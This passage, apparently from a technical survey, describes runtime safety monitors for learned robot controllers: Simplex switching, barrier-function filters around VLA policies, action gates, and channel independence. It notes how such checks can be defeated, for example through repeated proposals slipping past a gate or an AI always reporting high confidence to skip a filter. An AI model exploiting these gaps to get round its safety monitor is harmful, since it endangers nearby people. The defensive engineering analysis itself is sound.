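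The Simplex architecture lets its controllers differ. Two controllers are "analytically redundant" if both meet the same requirements, even if their outputs differ. An oxygen mask is analytically redundant to an aircraft's pressurised cabin, since either keeps the passengers alive. Simplex lets new software run as long as the machine stays within the requirements, and otherwise gives control to a trusted "safety unit". The new software can reach the rest of the system only through the safety unit, which can therefore cut off its access. At demonstrations, the team invited the audience to rewrite the program balancing an inverted pendulum and insert any bugs they liked. According to their report, these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) later applied the design to a process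 that deposits thin films in chip manufacturing.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow, verified one. The fast program may rearrange the items but not change them, and a checker checks the order of its output in one pass. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct, whoever wrote the fast program.

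Controlling a machine is harder, because there is often no way to check whether a single command is correct. Sha's solution is for the monitor to check only that the command will leave the machine in a state the backup can handle. He gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

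Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify: faults in the complex software must not corrupt the monitor or the backup (isolation, discussed later), the backup must always run on time, and the backup must work correctly under all the faults the designers assumed. Lecture slides from Purdue University on Sha's earlier paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* add that the complex controller should meet the same rigorous standard as the backup. A learned model cannot currently meet that standard, so a Simplex design that uses one relies more on the monitor and the backup than the original did.

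### The recoverable set and the switching rule

Let S be the set of safe states, for example all those in which a robot is upright. The recoverable set R contains the states from which the backup can keep the machine in S from then on:

R = { x(0) : x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0 when the backup is in control }

R is smaller than S. A humanoid that is upright but already toppling is in S but not in R, because no controller can save it. A monitor that switches only once the machine has left S will always switch too late.

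Checking whether the machine is in R now is also too late, because the primary channel stays in control until the monitor's next decision and then until the switch takes effect. If T is the time between decisions and δ is the switching delay, the monitor may accept a proposed action u only if

Reach(x, u, T + δ) ⊆ R

Reach is the set of states the machine could be in after that time, starting from x. During T the action is known, because the primary channel has just proposed it. During δ the primary channel may do anything the motors allow, so the monitor has to cover the worst case. If any of the resulting states lies outside R, the backup takes over at once, while the machine is still recoverable.

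Control engineers usually find R, or part of it, by looking for a Lyapunov function, a function V(x) that behaves like energy and that the backup always reduces. If V is below some value c when the backup takes control, it stays below c. If all states with V below c are safe, they belong to R. Yang, Islam and colleagues use a related proof, the barrier certificate, which shows that no trajectory under the backup can cross from the recoverable region into the unsafe one.

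### A humanoid that balances without stepping

A standing robot can be modelled as an inverted pendulum, with all its mass at one point at height h above the ankles. Let x be the horizontal distance of this centre of mass from the middle of the feet, and v its speed. The ankles determine the point p under the feet at which the ground pushes back. They can move p by at most L in either direction before a foot starts to tip. For small movements, the centre of mass accelerates away from p:

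dv/dt = w²(x − p), where w = √(g/h) and |p| ≤ L

The quantity ξ = x + v/w combines position and speed. From the equation above, it changes at the rate

dξ/dt = w(ξ − p)

Suppose the robot is moving forwards. The backup can at most push with the toes, which sets p = L. The right-hand side is then negative if ξ is less than L, so ξ shrinks. If ξ is greater than L, it grows whatever the ankles do, and the robot falls unless it takes a step. The recoverable set is therefore all states with |x + v/w| < L. The question of how large an error a limited force can still correct also arises in Wan's *Control of a Simple Case of Inherently Unstable Systems*, for a pendulum on a motor-driven cart.

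With the centre of mass at 0.9 metres, w is about 3.3 per second. Suppose the feet allow L = 0.1 metres in each direction, and the robot leans 0.02 metres forwards while moving at 0.2 metres per second. Then ξ = 0.02 + 0.2/3.3 = 0.081 metres, which is less than 0.1, so the robot is recoverable. The backup would bring ξ to zero in about half a second by pushing as hard as the feet permit.

But the AI may push the wrong way until the switch takes effect. The worst it can do is to set p = −L for the whole time τ = T + δ. Solving the equation for ξ gives the highest value from which the backup can still recover afterwards:

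ξ(max) = L(2e^(−wτ) − 1)

| Time for which the AI may push the wrong way | Highest acceptable ξ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 m |
| 20 ms | 0.087 m |
| 50 ms | 0.070 m |
| 100 ms | 0.044 m |
| 200 ms | 0.003 m |

If the switch takes 50 milliseconds, the threshold is about 0.070 metres, so by 0.081 the monitor should already have acted. If it had not, 50 milliseconds of wrong pushing would have taken ξ to 0.113 metres, and the robot would have fallen even though its backup worked. From 0.081 metres, the backup has to be in control within 31 milliseconds, but the safety PLC in the Siemens cell described earlier took 30 to 61 milliseconds just to issue a stop. If the switch takes longer than 210 milliseconds, no state is acceptable, because a wrong push of that length topples even a robot standing upright and still.

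Measurement errors narrow the margin further. If the speed estimate can be wrong by 0.05 metres per second, ξ can be wrong by 0.015 metres, and the threshold for 50 milliseconds falls to 0.054 metres. A robot that may step can recover from higher values, but only if the ground where it needs to put its foot is clear.

Recovery also slows near the edge of the set. From 1 millimetre inside the limit, the backup needs 1.4 seconds to bring ξ to zero, and a small disturbance during that time would make it fail. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing backup designs for setting no real-time deadline for correcting the machine's course. With such a deadline, a state counts as recoverable only if the backup can recover from it in time.

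### Handing control back

Once the backup has stabilised the machine, the primary channel can resume its task, but it should not regain control as soon as ξ falls back below 0.070 metres, the threshold at which the monitor took over. If the AI is still pushing the robot forwards, ξ will exceed the threshold again within a cycle or two, the backup will take over again, and the two controllers will alternate several times a second. This alternation, known as chattering, wears out the drives, and the repeated jolts can excite vibrations that the pendulum model does not include.

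The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means a stricter threshold for handing back control than for taking over. The humanoid's monitor might take over at 0.070 metres and hand back only below 0.035. Another remedy is to keep the backup in control for a minimum time. If the AI keeps making the same mistake, both remedies only slow the alternation, so a designer may also want to limit how many times the AI can regain control before a person has looked at the cause.

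The AI also has to be ready before it takes back control. Sha and colleagues addressed this in 1995, when they replaced one program with another on a running machine. The new program first received the current inputs and computed its commands without controlling anything, and the system waited for those commands to settle before switching. A learned model could run in the background in the same way while the backup is in control. The monitor could then check whether the model's first command would immediately trigger another takeover.

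### Several backups on a delivery robot

With a single backup, the AI has to stay inside one fixed recoverable set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, October 2026) describes a design that uses more than one backup. The paper's robot delivers parcels on two driven wheels and must stay within 1 metre of a planned path along the pavement. Its state consists of its sideways distance from the path and its error in heading. Both backups steer towards a point further along the path. One drives at 1.0 metre per second and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 metres per second and usually recovers sooner.

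Most of the computation takes place before the robot drives. A program divides the possible states into cells and, for each cell and each range of path curvature, bounds every trajectory that could start there. It keeps the cell if all trajectories stay within 1 metre of the path and end in a small region where the backup provably converges. The computation took about 100 minutes per backup on a laptop. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates the curvature of the path ahead and keeps only the cells that are safe for all the curvatures expected during a recovery. This set is larger than one that has to be safe on every possible bend.

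Every 50 milliseconds, the monitor predicts where the proposed action would take the robot and allows the action if at least one backup could recover from there. If none could, the backup that last passed this test takes over. During the recovery, control may pass to a faster backup but never to a slower one, so the backups cannot alternate endlessly. Control returns to the primary channel once the robot is inside the small region around the path.

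Jäger and colleagues tested the design by reversing the primary controller's steering. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same simplified equations as the proofs, predicting 50 milliseconds ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. With both backups available, the monitor could wait until the robot was 0.44 metres off the path on average, a fairly small gain over the 0.41 and 0.39 metres for each backup alone.

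On the real robot, the same 50-millisecond prediction failed badly. The figures below are totals of the published results for all backup configurations and three path curvatures.

| Prediction horizon | Takeovers | Times the robot strayed beyond 1 m | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 250 ms | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 500 ms | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 750 ms | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

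The proofs hold for the equations, but the equations leave out wheel slip, motor lag and acceleration limits. A longer horizon provides a safety margin by making the monitor act earlier, but the team chose the horizon by experiment and has not proved that it is sufficient. Seventy takeovers without a violation are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 4% per takeover. All three violations at 500 milliseconds occurred when both backups were in use and the faster one took over directly, so adding a backup also introduced a new way to fail.

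The monitor's estimate of the curvature involves a similar compromise. If it averages over many points on the path, it can underestimate a sharp bend and fail to intervene when it should. If it uses only a few points, noise in the data causes needless interventions.

In the last test, the primary controller was a neural network that had learned from a person's driving. With a horizon of 600 milliseconds, it completed three runs on an urban track, stayed within 0.41 metres of the path and needed about one takeover per run, none longer than 1.05 seconds. The monitor's calculation took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst. The monitor therefore takes little computing time and interrupts a network that drives well only rarely and briefly. Three runs with three takeovers are weak evidence of how it would handle a network that drives badly. The safety requirement also covered only the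 distance from the path and did not include avoiding pedestrians.

### The case for Simplex around learned controllers

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent argument for this use of Simplex in their research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They too regard full verification of general-purpose models as a remote goal, so they propose separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but it has authority over the machine only while the monitor can confirm the conditions on which the safety argument rests. The backup can simply brake, hover or drive slowly, as long as engineers can prove that this keeps the machine safe within a defined range of conditions.

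The monitor proposed by Zheng and colleagues would check more than Sha's did. Besides the physical state, it would check whether the model's assumptions still hold, for instance whether the sensors are working well enough and whether uncertainty about the scene has grown too large. Rising uncertainty could first restrict single actions (the subject of the next section) and then cause a switch to the backup, so the monitor could react before the machine gets near the edge of the recoverable set. The extra checks also make the monitor more complex, and at some point it becomes hard to verify. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to set some of its thresholds by testing, which provides empirical evidence but not a formal guarantee.

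The agenda does not report a test of the complete scheme. It relies on the logic of its argument and on separate results for the parts, such as collision checks that run fast enough for a learned navigation controller.

### Cars with a learned and a classical driving stack

Carmakers are beginning to use a related arrangement. NVIDIA describes its DRIVE AV software as a "dual-stack architecture". One stack is an end-to-end AI system built on Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model for driving. The other is perception and planning software that the company calls safety-certified. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says that independent safety checks accompany the Alpamayo model as part of a safety system named Halos. NVIDIA text republished by Self Driving Cars 360 describes a layer of Halos made up of deterministic, rule-based functions, such as automatic emergency braking,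 that are designed to behave within defined bounds. According to the newsletter Turing Post, which cites NVIDIA's Ali Kani, the second, classical stack runs in parallel with the AI and provides redundancy, verification and explicit guardrails.

Whether a parallel classical stack counts as a Simplex backup depends on the arbiter, the component that decides which stack controls the car. Under the Simplex rule, the arbiter follows the learned plan only while the classical stack could still bring the car to safety afterwards. The safety claim can then rest on the classical stack and the arbiter. If the arbiter instead scores both plans and picks the better one, safety also depends on the scores being right, because the arbiter will follow a dangerous learned plan if it scores better. A Simplex safety case would therefore need to document the switching condition, the longest switching delay and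 the situations from which the classical stack can recover. The KTH supervisor at least has a stated switching condition, a limit on estimated risk.

An emergency-braking backup is far easier to verify than a complete classical planner, but only the planner can drive the car out of traffic.

Experience on the road is still limited. NVIDIA planned to launch the dual stack in the Mercedes-Benz CLA in the United States by the end of 2026 as a level 2 system, which a human driver must supervise at all times. A good safety record would therefore not prove that the classical stack is a sufficient backup without a driver's supervision. *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* (Potter, October 2026) reported that Volvo, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen's commercial vehicle division and others were building robotaxis, vans and trucks on NVIDIA's computing platform. None of these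 projects was yet running as a full commercial service on public roads.

### When nobody can compute the recoverable set

The main objection to Simplex is that its central quantity is hard to compute for the machines that need it most. The delivery robot has two state variables. A humanoid with 30 joints has at least 60, because each joint has a position and a speed. Dividing each variable into only ten intervals would produce 100 cells for the delivery robot and at least 10⁶⁰ for the humanoid, far more than any computer could check one by one.

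The monitor does not need the full set of states from which the backup controller can recover. The machine stays safe if the monitor uses only the states that engineers have proven recoverable and treats all others as unrecoverable. But if the proven set is small, the monitor takes control away from the AI in many situations where the backup could still have recovered later, and the AI may act too rarely to be of much use.

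Doing part of the calculation while the machine runs can reduce this problem. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) describes a method that calculates where the machine could go next from its current state, ignoring everything out of reach at that moment. For an inverted pendulum with limited force, this more than doubled the region the designers could verify, and the method ran on small embedded processors. Jäger and colleagues note that such calculations are demanding for complex machines and may not finish in time, so they prefer to do most of the work in advance. A missed deadline need not be dangerous if the monitor then switches to the backup, but it does cause a needless intervention.

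Engineers can also use a simplified model. Modelling the humanoid as a pendulum reduces its 60 variables to two, and engineers can compute the pendulum's recoverable set by hand. The drawback is the gap between model and machine, which also appeared on the delivery robot, where a design with a proof strayed by 11 metres. Designers can allow for the gap with a margin, but they have to measure the gap, and measure it again when the machine changes. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that a physical failure, such as a damaged motor, changes how the machine responds, so the original backup and its recoverable set may no longer be valid. Their extension, RSimplex, adds a monitor for such changes and a backup designed to tolerate them.

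In open surroundings, the recoverable set also depends on what other people do, a difficulty that faster computers will not remove. A car at 50 kilometres per hour that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a half-second delay needs about 21 metres to stop. If a child steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, the car is outside its recoverable set, although neither the AI nor the monitor has made a mistake. At 30 kilometres per hour, the car would stop in about 9 metres. The monitor can keep the car recoverable only by limiting its speed beside parked vehicles before anyone appears. The designers have to decide in advance which sudden appearances to allow for, because a car that allowed for all of them could hardly move in a busy street.

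## Limiting or refusing individual actions

When the AI proposes a dangerous action, a Simplex monitor takes control away from it altogether, while a safety filter first tries to correct the action. The filter sits between the AI and the motors and checks each proposed action. It passes safe actions unchanged and replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. For example, if an arm would reach past a glass a little too fast, the filter slows it down and the arm carries on with its task. If no safe substitute exists, the filter refuses the action and a fallback takes over, such as a protective stop or a backup controller.

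### Control barrier functions

Many of these filters use a control barrier function. The designer chooses a function h of the machine's state x that measures the safety margin, such as the distance to a person minus the minimum allowed distance. A state is safe when h(x) ≥ 0, and the filter has to keep h from becoming negative.

A filter could simply forbid every action that reduces h, but an arm could then never move closer to a person, even from five metres away. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a looser condition, which lets the margin shrink, but more slowly the smaller it gets:

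dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so h can fall no further once it reaches zero. A machine that starts in a safe state and always meets this condition stays safe. The filter looks for the action u that meets the condition and differs least from the AI's proposal u(AI):

minimise ‖u − u(AI)‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

For many machines dh/dt depends linearly on u, which makes this a quadratic program, which computers can solve in milliseconds. Ames and colleagues add the task to the same program as a soft constraint. In their cruise-control example, the car holds the driver's chosen speed only while it can also keep a safe distance from the car in front.

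Suppose an arm must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person and is now 0.9 metres away, so h = 0.4 metres. The designer chooses α(h) = 2h, which caps the approach speed at 2 per second times the margin. As long as the person stands still, h shrinks at exactly the approach speed v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 m/s

The AI proposes moving the arm towards the person at 1.5 metres per second, but the motors receive 0.8, the closest permitted speed. A proposal of 0.6 would have passed unchanged, as would a movement away from the person. If the AI keeps proposing 1.5, the cap falls as the arm gets closer, and the arm never comes within half a metre of the person. After half a second the arm is 0.65 metres away and the cap is 0.29 metres per second. After a full second it is 0.55 metres away and the cap is 0.11.

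The factor of 2 is a design choice. A factor of 5 would at first allow the proposed speed of 1.5 metres per second, but the arm would soon have to brake at 7.5 metres per second squared to follow the falling cap. The UR10e arm brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, which is enough for a factor of 2, since following the cap from 0.8 metres per second requires 1.6 metres per second squared.

If the person walks towards the arm at 0.3 metres per second, the cap drops to 0.5 metres per second. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the arm would have to retreat at 0.8. If it cannot retreat that fast, no action meets the condition and the filter has to use its fallback. Strictly, h is a control barrier function only if some available action meets the condition in every state. Finding such a function for a machine with limited motors is hard for much the same reason as finding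 a recoverable set.

### Results with vision-language-action models

In 2026 several teams put such filters around π0.5, a widely used VLA, without retraining it. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) builds a map of occupied space from depth sensors and uses it to compute a function h that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space. The filter applies the barrier condition at points spread over the whole arm and any object it is holding. The team tested it in 1,600 simulated episodes of SafeLIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks with obstacles. Leaving out the points on the held object lowered the share of collision-free episodes from 91.2% to 76.7%.

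*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks one designated hazard as it moves. The barrier calculation takes about 2 milliseconds on a laptop processor. In the simulations, the hazards moved at 5 centimetres per second, about one-thirtieth of walking speed. In tests on a small real arm, a person carried the hazard across the arm's path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it.

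*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tests a different kind of filter, which predicts the outcome of each movement the AI proposes. The filter copies the simulator's exact state and plays the movement forward for half a second. If the movement would push a bystander object, press too hard or tilt a carried object too far, the filter tries 15 other proposals from the AI. If all 16 fail, it tries two fixed escape motions. It then runs whichever movement causes the fewest predicted violations. No real robot has an exact copy of its surroundings, and the calculation took 5 to 8 seconds whenever the first proposal was unsafe, so the experiment shows only what near-perfect prediction could achieve.

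The table gives results with and without each filter. It also includes a real-arm test from *Intervention-Robust VLA*, in which an obstacle always blocked the direct path.

| Test | Runs without a safety violation | Task success | Safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulated clutter | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 18.3% → 52.1% |
| Agarwal, simulated moving hazards | 34.4% → 72.7% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |
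| Bolla, simulated long tasks | 70.5% → 94.0% | 88.0% → 83.0% | up 19.5 points |
| *Intervention-Robust VLA*, real arm, sponge into basket | 0% → 100% | 30% → 5% | 0% → 5% |

All four filters prevented most of the violations in simulation or on the real arm, though the tests used different definitions of a violation. Agarwal counts any disturbance of the hazard by more than a millimetre as a violation. If only recorded contacts between the robot and the hazard are counted, the collision rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

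The effect on task success varies much more. A filter can raise it by preventing collisions that would have ruined the task, but can also lower it by pushing the arm into positions absent from the training data, where the model performs badly. In the sponge test, the filtered robot almost never finished. The team then replaced 150 of the 200 training demonstrations with ones that reached the goal along varied paths. With the filter still in place, success rose to 65%, or 75% if the demonstrations also included obstacles. Without the filter, the retrained models still collided in 20% and 35% of runs, so the filter was still needed.

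Averages can also hide losses. In one of the four SafeLIBERO task groups, the filter of Wilkinson and colleagues raised collision avoidance from 26.8% to 94.2% but cut task success from 49.5% to 39.0%. Often the filter had moved the arm off its path, and the model then tried to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch. (What such lost productivity costs is a subject for a later section.)

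### Authorising whole actions

A motion filter prevents only harm that the designer has expressed in h, so it would not stop the first section's kitchen robot from pouring cleaning fluid into a drinking glass. To prevent this, the safety channel needs an action gate, a component that judges the whole action, "pour from this bottle into this glass", and decides whether to allow it.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes such a gate, called "runtime admission". Before the robot uses a capability, the gate compares the current conditions, including the tools, payload, types of object and distance to people, with the conditions in which there is evidence that the capability is safe. It then allows, restricts or denies the action, or refers it to a person. The check continues during the action because a person may walk in halfway through. Such a gate would help with the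 robot that picks up a knife instead of a bracket, because it could refuse actions on any type of object that nobody has assessed.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review, treats the gate as a function that takes the proposed action, the estimated state, the active constraints and evidence about how reliable the state estimate is. In its main example, a warehouse robot proposes to drive at 1.2 metres per second, a speed at which it needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a 0.2-metre reserve. If the robot can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the gate must block or slow the movement. A motion filter could do the same calculation, but if it relies on an outdated map that shows a clear aisle where a pallet now stands, it will pass the command. A gate that also checks the map's age can refuse it. The review calls passing the command in this case a silent failure,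 because every component keeps running normally while the robot acts on false information about its surroundings.

After surveying eleven lines of research, Or concludes that none of them provides a complete check between a black-box model and the motors. Control barrier functions take the state and the safe set as given. Language-model guardrails check whether an instruction is harmful, but "move to the target pallet" is harmless even when the aisle is blocked. Simplex-style monitors depend on a reliable assessment of the current state. The conclusion is convincing for robots that take open-ended instructions, but in a conventional factory cell, people do much of this work in advance when they assess the application. Or, who heads the company STATE16, did not build or test a gate, so the review does not show that one component can combine all these checks and remain simple enough to verify.

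The review also proposes measuring a gate by the share of invalid actions it stops, the share of valid actions it interrupts, and the share of invalid actions it stops before the machine is committed to them. The last measure matters because a correct refusal that comes too late for the robot to brake is in effect a missed intervention.

### The retry problem

When a gate refuses an action, the AI can usually propose another. A VLA samples its actions at random, so a second request often produces a different action, and some systems, such as Bolla's, generate many candidates from the start. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiple proposals can undermine a gate that looks reliable when tested on single proposals.

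Suppose the gate wrongly admits an unsafe action with probability α. If all of the AI's candidates are unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of k candidates gets through is

1 − (1 − α)^k

At α = 5%, if the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly admits at least one action is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. The risk rises with retries even if the AI is not trying to get past the gate, because the machine executes the first action admitted. If the gate makes the same error on every candidate, for instance because it has misread the scene, retrying adds nothing and the chance stays at 5%. In the worst case, the errors never coincide and the chance after ten tries is 50%. An error rate measured on single proposals is therefore a poor guide to the risk once the AI can retry.

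Learned checks are a particular concern because their error rates are high. *WAtcher* (2026) describes a model that judges each proposed movement before the robot makes it. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe movements, was 95.7% on a benchmark but only 85.3% on proposals from the robot's own AI. Bolla found that learned checks could recognise dangerous situations but could hardly tell which actions were safe in them. When the AI's first proposal was unsafe and safe alternatives existed, the best check picked a safe one 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice.

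A stricter test for each candidate helps only if the number of tries is limited. To keep the total risk at 5% over fifty tries, however the errors depend on one another, the gate could wrongly admit at most one unsafe action in a thousand. Wan and colleagues propose a different solution. The filter computes a set of admissible actions before it sees any proposal, then accepts only proposals from that set. The probability that this set contains any unsafe action must be small. The AI can then retry any number of times, because retrying does not change the set.

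The barrier filter in the worked example already does this. Its rule, "approach at no more than 0.8 metres per second", depends on the measured distance, not on the AI's proposed action.

### The separation theorem

Wan and colleagues use this idea to work out when a safety guarantee holds for any AI whatsoever. Let V(x) be the set of viable actions in state x, meaning those that keep the machine safe and leave the fallback able to take over. Let A(t) be the set that the filter certifies at time t. The first part of their theorem says that, for the worst possible AI,

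P(the machine executes a proposal that is not viable) = P(A(t) is not contained in V(x(t)))

A guarantee about proposals that does not depend on the AI requires certifying every action in A(t), because an AI that knows the true state could choose any unviable action left in the set. Certifying the whole set is also sufficient, since even a hostile AI would then have no harmful action to choose.

The second part covers a whole run of T decisions and bounds the probability that the machine ever violates its safety requirement:

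P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σ ε(t) + η

The exact state is unknown, so the filter uses a range of states that should include it. Γ is the probability that the true state falls outside this range at some point during the run. ε(t) is the probability that, at step t, the filter admits an action that is not viable for at least one state in the range. η is the risk left over from the design stage, including the risk that the fallback does not work as assumed in its safety case. Simplex is the special case with one proposal per decision, an exactly known state and a fixed switching rule.

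If the distance in the worked example is known only to within 0.1 metres, the person may be as close as 0.8 metres, so the filter has to cap the approach speed at 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 metres per second instead of 0.8. A more accurate sensor would let the arm move faster. No filter can be both reliable and useful when the sensors cannot distinguish two situations that call for different decisions.

The sum over ε(t) grows quickly because a filter that decides 20 times a second makes 72,000 decisions an hour. A one-in-a-million chance of error at each decision would allow a 7% risk per hour. To reach 10⁻⁶ per hour, the weaker end of PL d, the chance of error per decision would have to be about 10⁻¹¹, which is probably too low to demonstrate with any statistical test of a learned check. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend that the filter derive the set from the state estimate by a fixed, verified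 calculation, which makes every ε(t) zero and leaves only Γ and η.

The theorem also assumes that the AI cannot bypass the filter. The machine executes a proposal only if the proposal is in the certified set and otherwise engages the fallback, and the AI has no other route to the motors. The AI also must not influence the set in a way that weakens the guarantee. For example, if the filter skips its check whenever the AI reports high confidence, an AI can bypass it by always reporting high confidence. The AI may still suggest which actions to consider, as long as its suggestions can only shrink the certified set.

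Under these assumptions, developers can retrain or replace the AI, even during a run, without redoing the safety case, as long as the state estimate, the calculation of the set and the fallback stay the same. This freedom is the main attraction of the two-channel design, but it covers only changes to the AI. If a new model comes with a heavier gripper, the arm's stopping distance changes and the old certificate no longer applies. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise notes that tests do not carry over from one gripper, payload or workspace to another.

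### Where the AI's quality still affects safety

The theorem is sound, but the filters built around VLAs so far do not meet its conditions. When the optimisation in Agarwal's filter finds no solution, the filter executes the AI's unfiltered action, so the arm loses protection when it is in the most difficult position. Agarwal therefore presents the fall in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee. The filter could stop the arm instead, provided that stopping is safe in that position.

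Other designs let the AI influence the filter. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that reads the policy's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image the policy is using. This saves computation, but retraining the policy can change its attention and therefore the filter's behaviour, so a developer would have to test the filter again after an update.

The state estimate is a weak point in nearly all of these systems. In Bolla's experiment, a typical position error of about 3 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain on one benchmark and 34% on another. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that filters that inferred object positions from images were less reliable than filters given the true positions, and that their collision rates stayed high in two of the tasks. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute some of their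 remaining collisions to obstacles that no sensor had detected and to objects that slipped in the gripper. None of these studies gives a value for Γ, so nobody can calculate the theorem's bound for them.

Better perception would not remove all the remaining collisions. In one of Agarwal's moving-hazard tests, the collision rate fell only from 22.4% to 18.4% when the filter was given the hazard's exact shape and motion. The filter does not guard the elbow or upper arm, only approximates how the links will move, and does not account for the hazard's motion between updates.

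The fallback matters just as much. In Bolla's tests, when the AI's first proposal was unsafe, none of 64 candidates was safe in over 40% of cases. A filter that only chooses among the AI's own proposals then has no safe option, however accurate its predictions are. Bolla's two escape motions helped, but they carry no guarantee, and safety still depended on the AI's quality. With the same filter and exact predictions, π0.5 was safe in 94.0% of the long tasks, while another VLA, π0-FAST, reached only 63.4% on one of its benchmarks.

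The theorem also bounds only the risk for the worst AI, and the actual risk can be far lower with a good one. If a filter misses one unsafe proposal in a thousand, a dangerous action gets through about every thousand hours with an AI that makes one unsafe proposal an hour, and about every ten hours with an AI that makes a hundred. An update that makes the AI propose unsafe actions more often can therefore make the machine more dangerous even though the filter has not changed. Developers can leave the AI out of the safety case only if the risk is acceptable for the worst AI they can imagine. A scanner and a safety PLC that stop a fixed arm can meet that standard for collisions with people. For a filter that finds obstacles with cameras, developers still need to repeat the collision tests after each update to the AI.

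## Independence between the channels

The argument for two channels depends on their independence, which engineers define as meaning that the AI cannot disable the safety channel and no single event defeats both. To judge independence, engineers need a list of everything the two channels share.

### What the channels can have in common

| Shared item | Example of an event that defeats both channels |
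|---|---|
| Sensors | Dirt on the only laser scanner hides a person from both |
| Processor | The chip overheats and both programs crash |
| Power supply | A voltage dip makes both controllers calculate wrongly |
| Clock | The clock runs slow, so every deadline comes late, including the watchdog's |
| Network | Camera images for the AI delay the safety channel's stop message |
| Software libraries | A bug in a geometry library gives both the same wrong distance |
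| Training data | Two learned detectors have never seen a person lying on the floor |
| Requirements | The specification assumes that nobody approaches from behind |
| Development team | The same engineers misread the braking data for both channels |
| Update path | One faulty or malicious update reaches both |

Some shared components do little harm when they fail. If a fixed arm and its safety PLC share a power supply and the supply goes dead, the arm stops. A shared supply is a serious weakness, however, if it can deliver too high a voltage or if it powers a humanoid that needs power to stay balanced. The designer therefore has to check whether the failure of each shared component could leave the machine in danger and unprotected.

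A wiring diagram shows whether the channels share a sensor, but not whether they share a mistaken requirement. Software that prepares sensor data is also easy to overlook. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the example of a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia. Airbus uses diverse software in its flight controls, but the program that removed false spikes from one sensor's data had no diverse backup, and its algorithm was poor.

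### Separation, diversity and independent failures

Separation means that one channel cannot disturb the other. A crash, an overload or an attack in the AI's software leaves the safety channel's memory, timing and outputs unchanged. Diversity means that the channels differ in design, for instance in their sensors, algorithms or chips. Failures are statistically independent if the failure of one channel makes the failure of the other no more likely. Only then can an engineer multiply the two probabilities:

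P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

Two identical PLCs in separate cabinets have separation but no diversity, so a bug in the program they share can stop both from acting. A neural network and a hand-written braking routine on one computer are diverse, but they lack separation if the network can use up the memory that the routine needs. A camera-based AI and a laser scanner on its own PLC can have both separation and diversity and still tend to fail together, because heavy fog impairs both.

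Separate development teams do not solve this problem. Littlewood and Rushby report that careful experiments with independently written programs found no basis for assuming independent failures. Some situations are hard for everyone, so a failure in one program makes it more likely that the situation is a hard one and that the other program will fail too. (The next section covers what this does to the combined failure rate.)

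Diversity still helps. IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' research institute, describes a paper-cutting guillotine whose blade moves only if the operator presses two buttons within half a second of each other, which keeps both hands away from the blade. One channel checks the buttons with a microcontroller running software, and the other with a chip whose logic is built into its circuits. A programming error in the microcontroller is unlikely to be repeated in the other chip. Because of this diversity, the designers could develop the software to the requirements for PL d, although the whole function had to reach PL e. But both chips apply the same half-second rule, so if the rule were wrong, both would let the blade move at the wrong moment.

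### Three ways to divide the hardware

The safety channel can run on its own computer, on a dedicated processor inside the AI's chip, or in an isolated software domain on the same processor as the AI.

| | Separate safety PLC | Safety processor on the AI's chip | Isolated domains on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety channel's own parts | Processor, memory, clock, usually its sensors | Processor cores, often memory and clock | Assigned cores, memory areas and ports |
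| Parts it still shares | Mains supply, cabinet | Also the silicon, cooling and often the chip's power supply | Also memory buses, some caches and the software that divides the machine |
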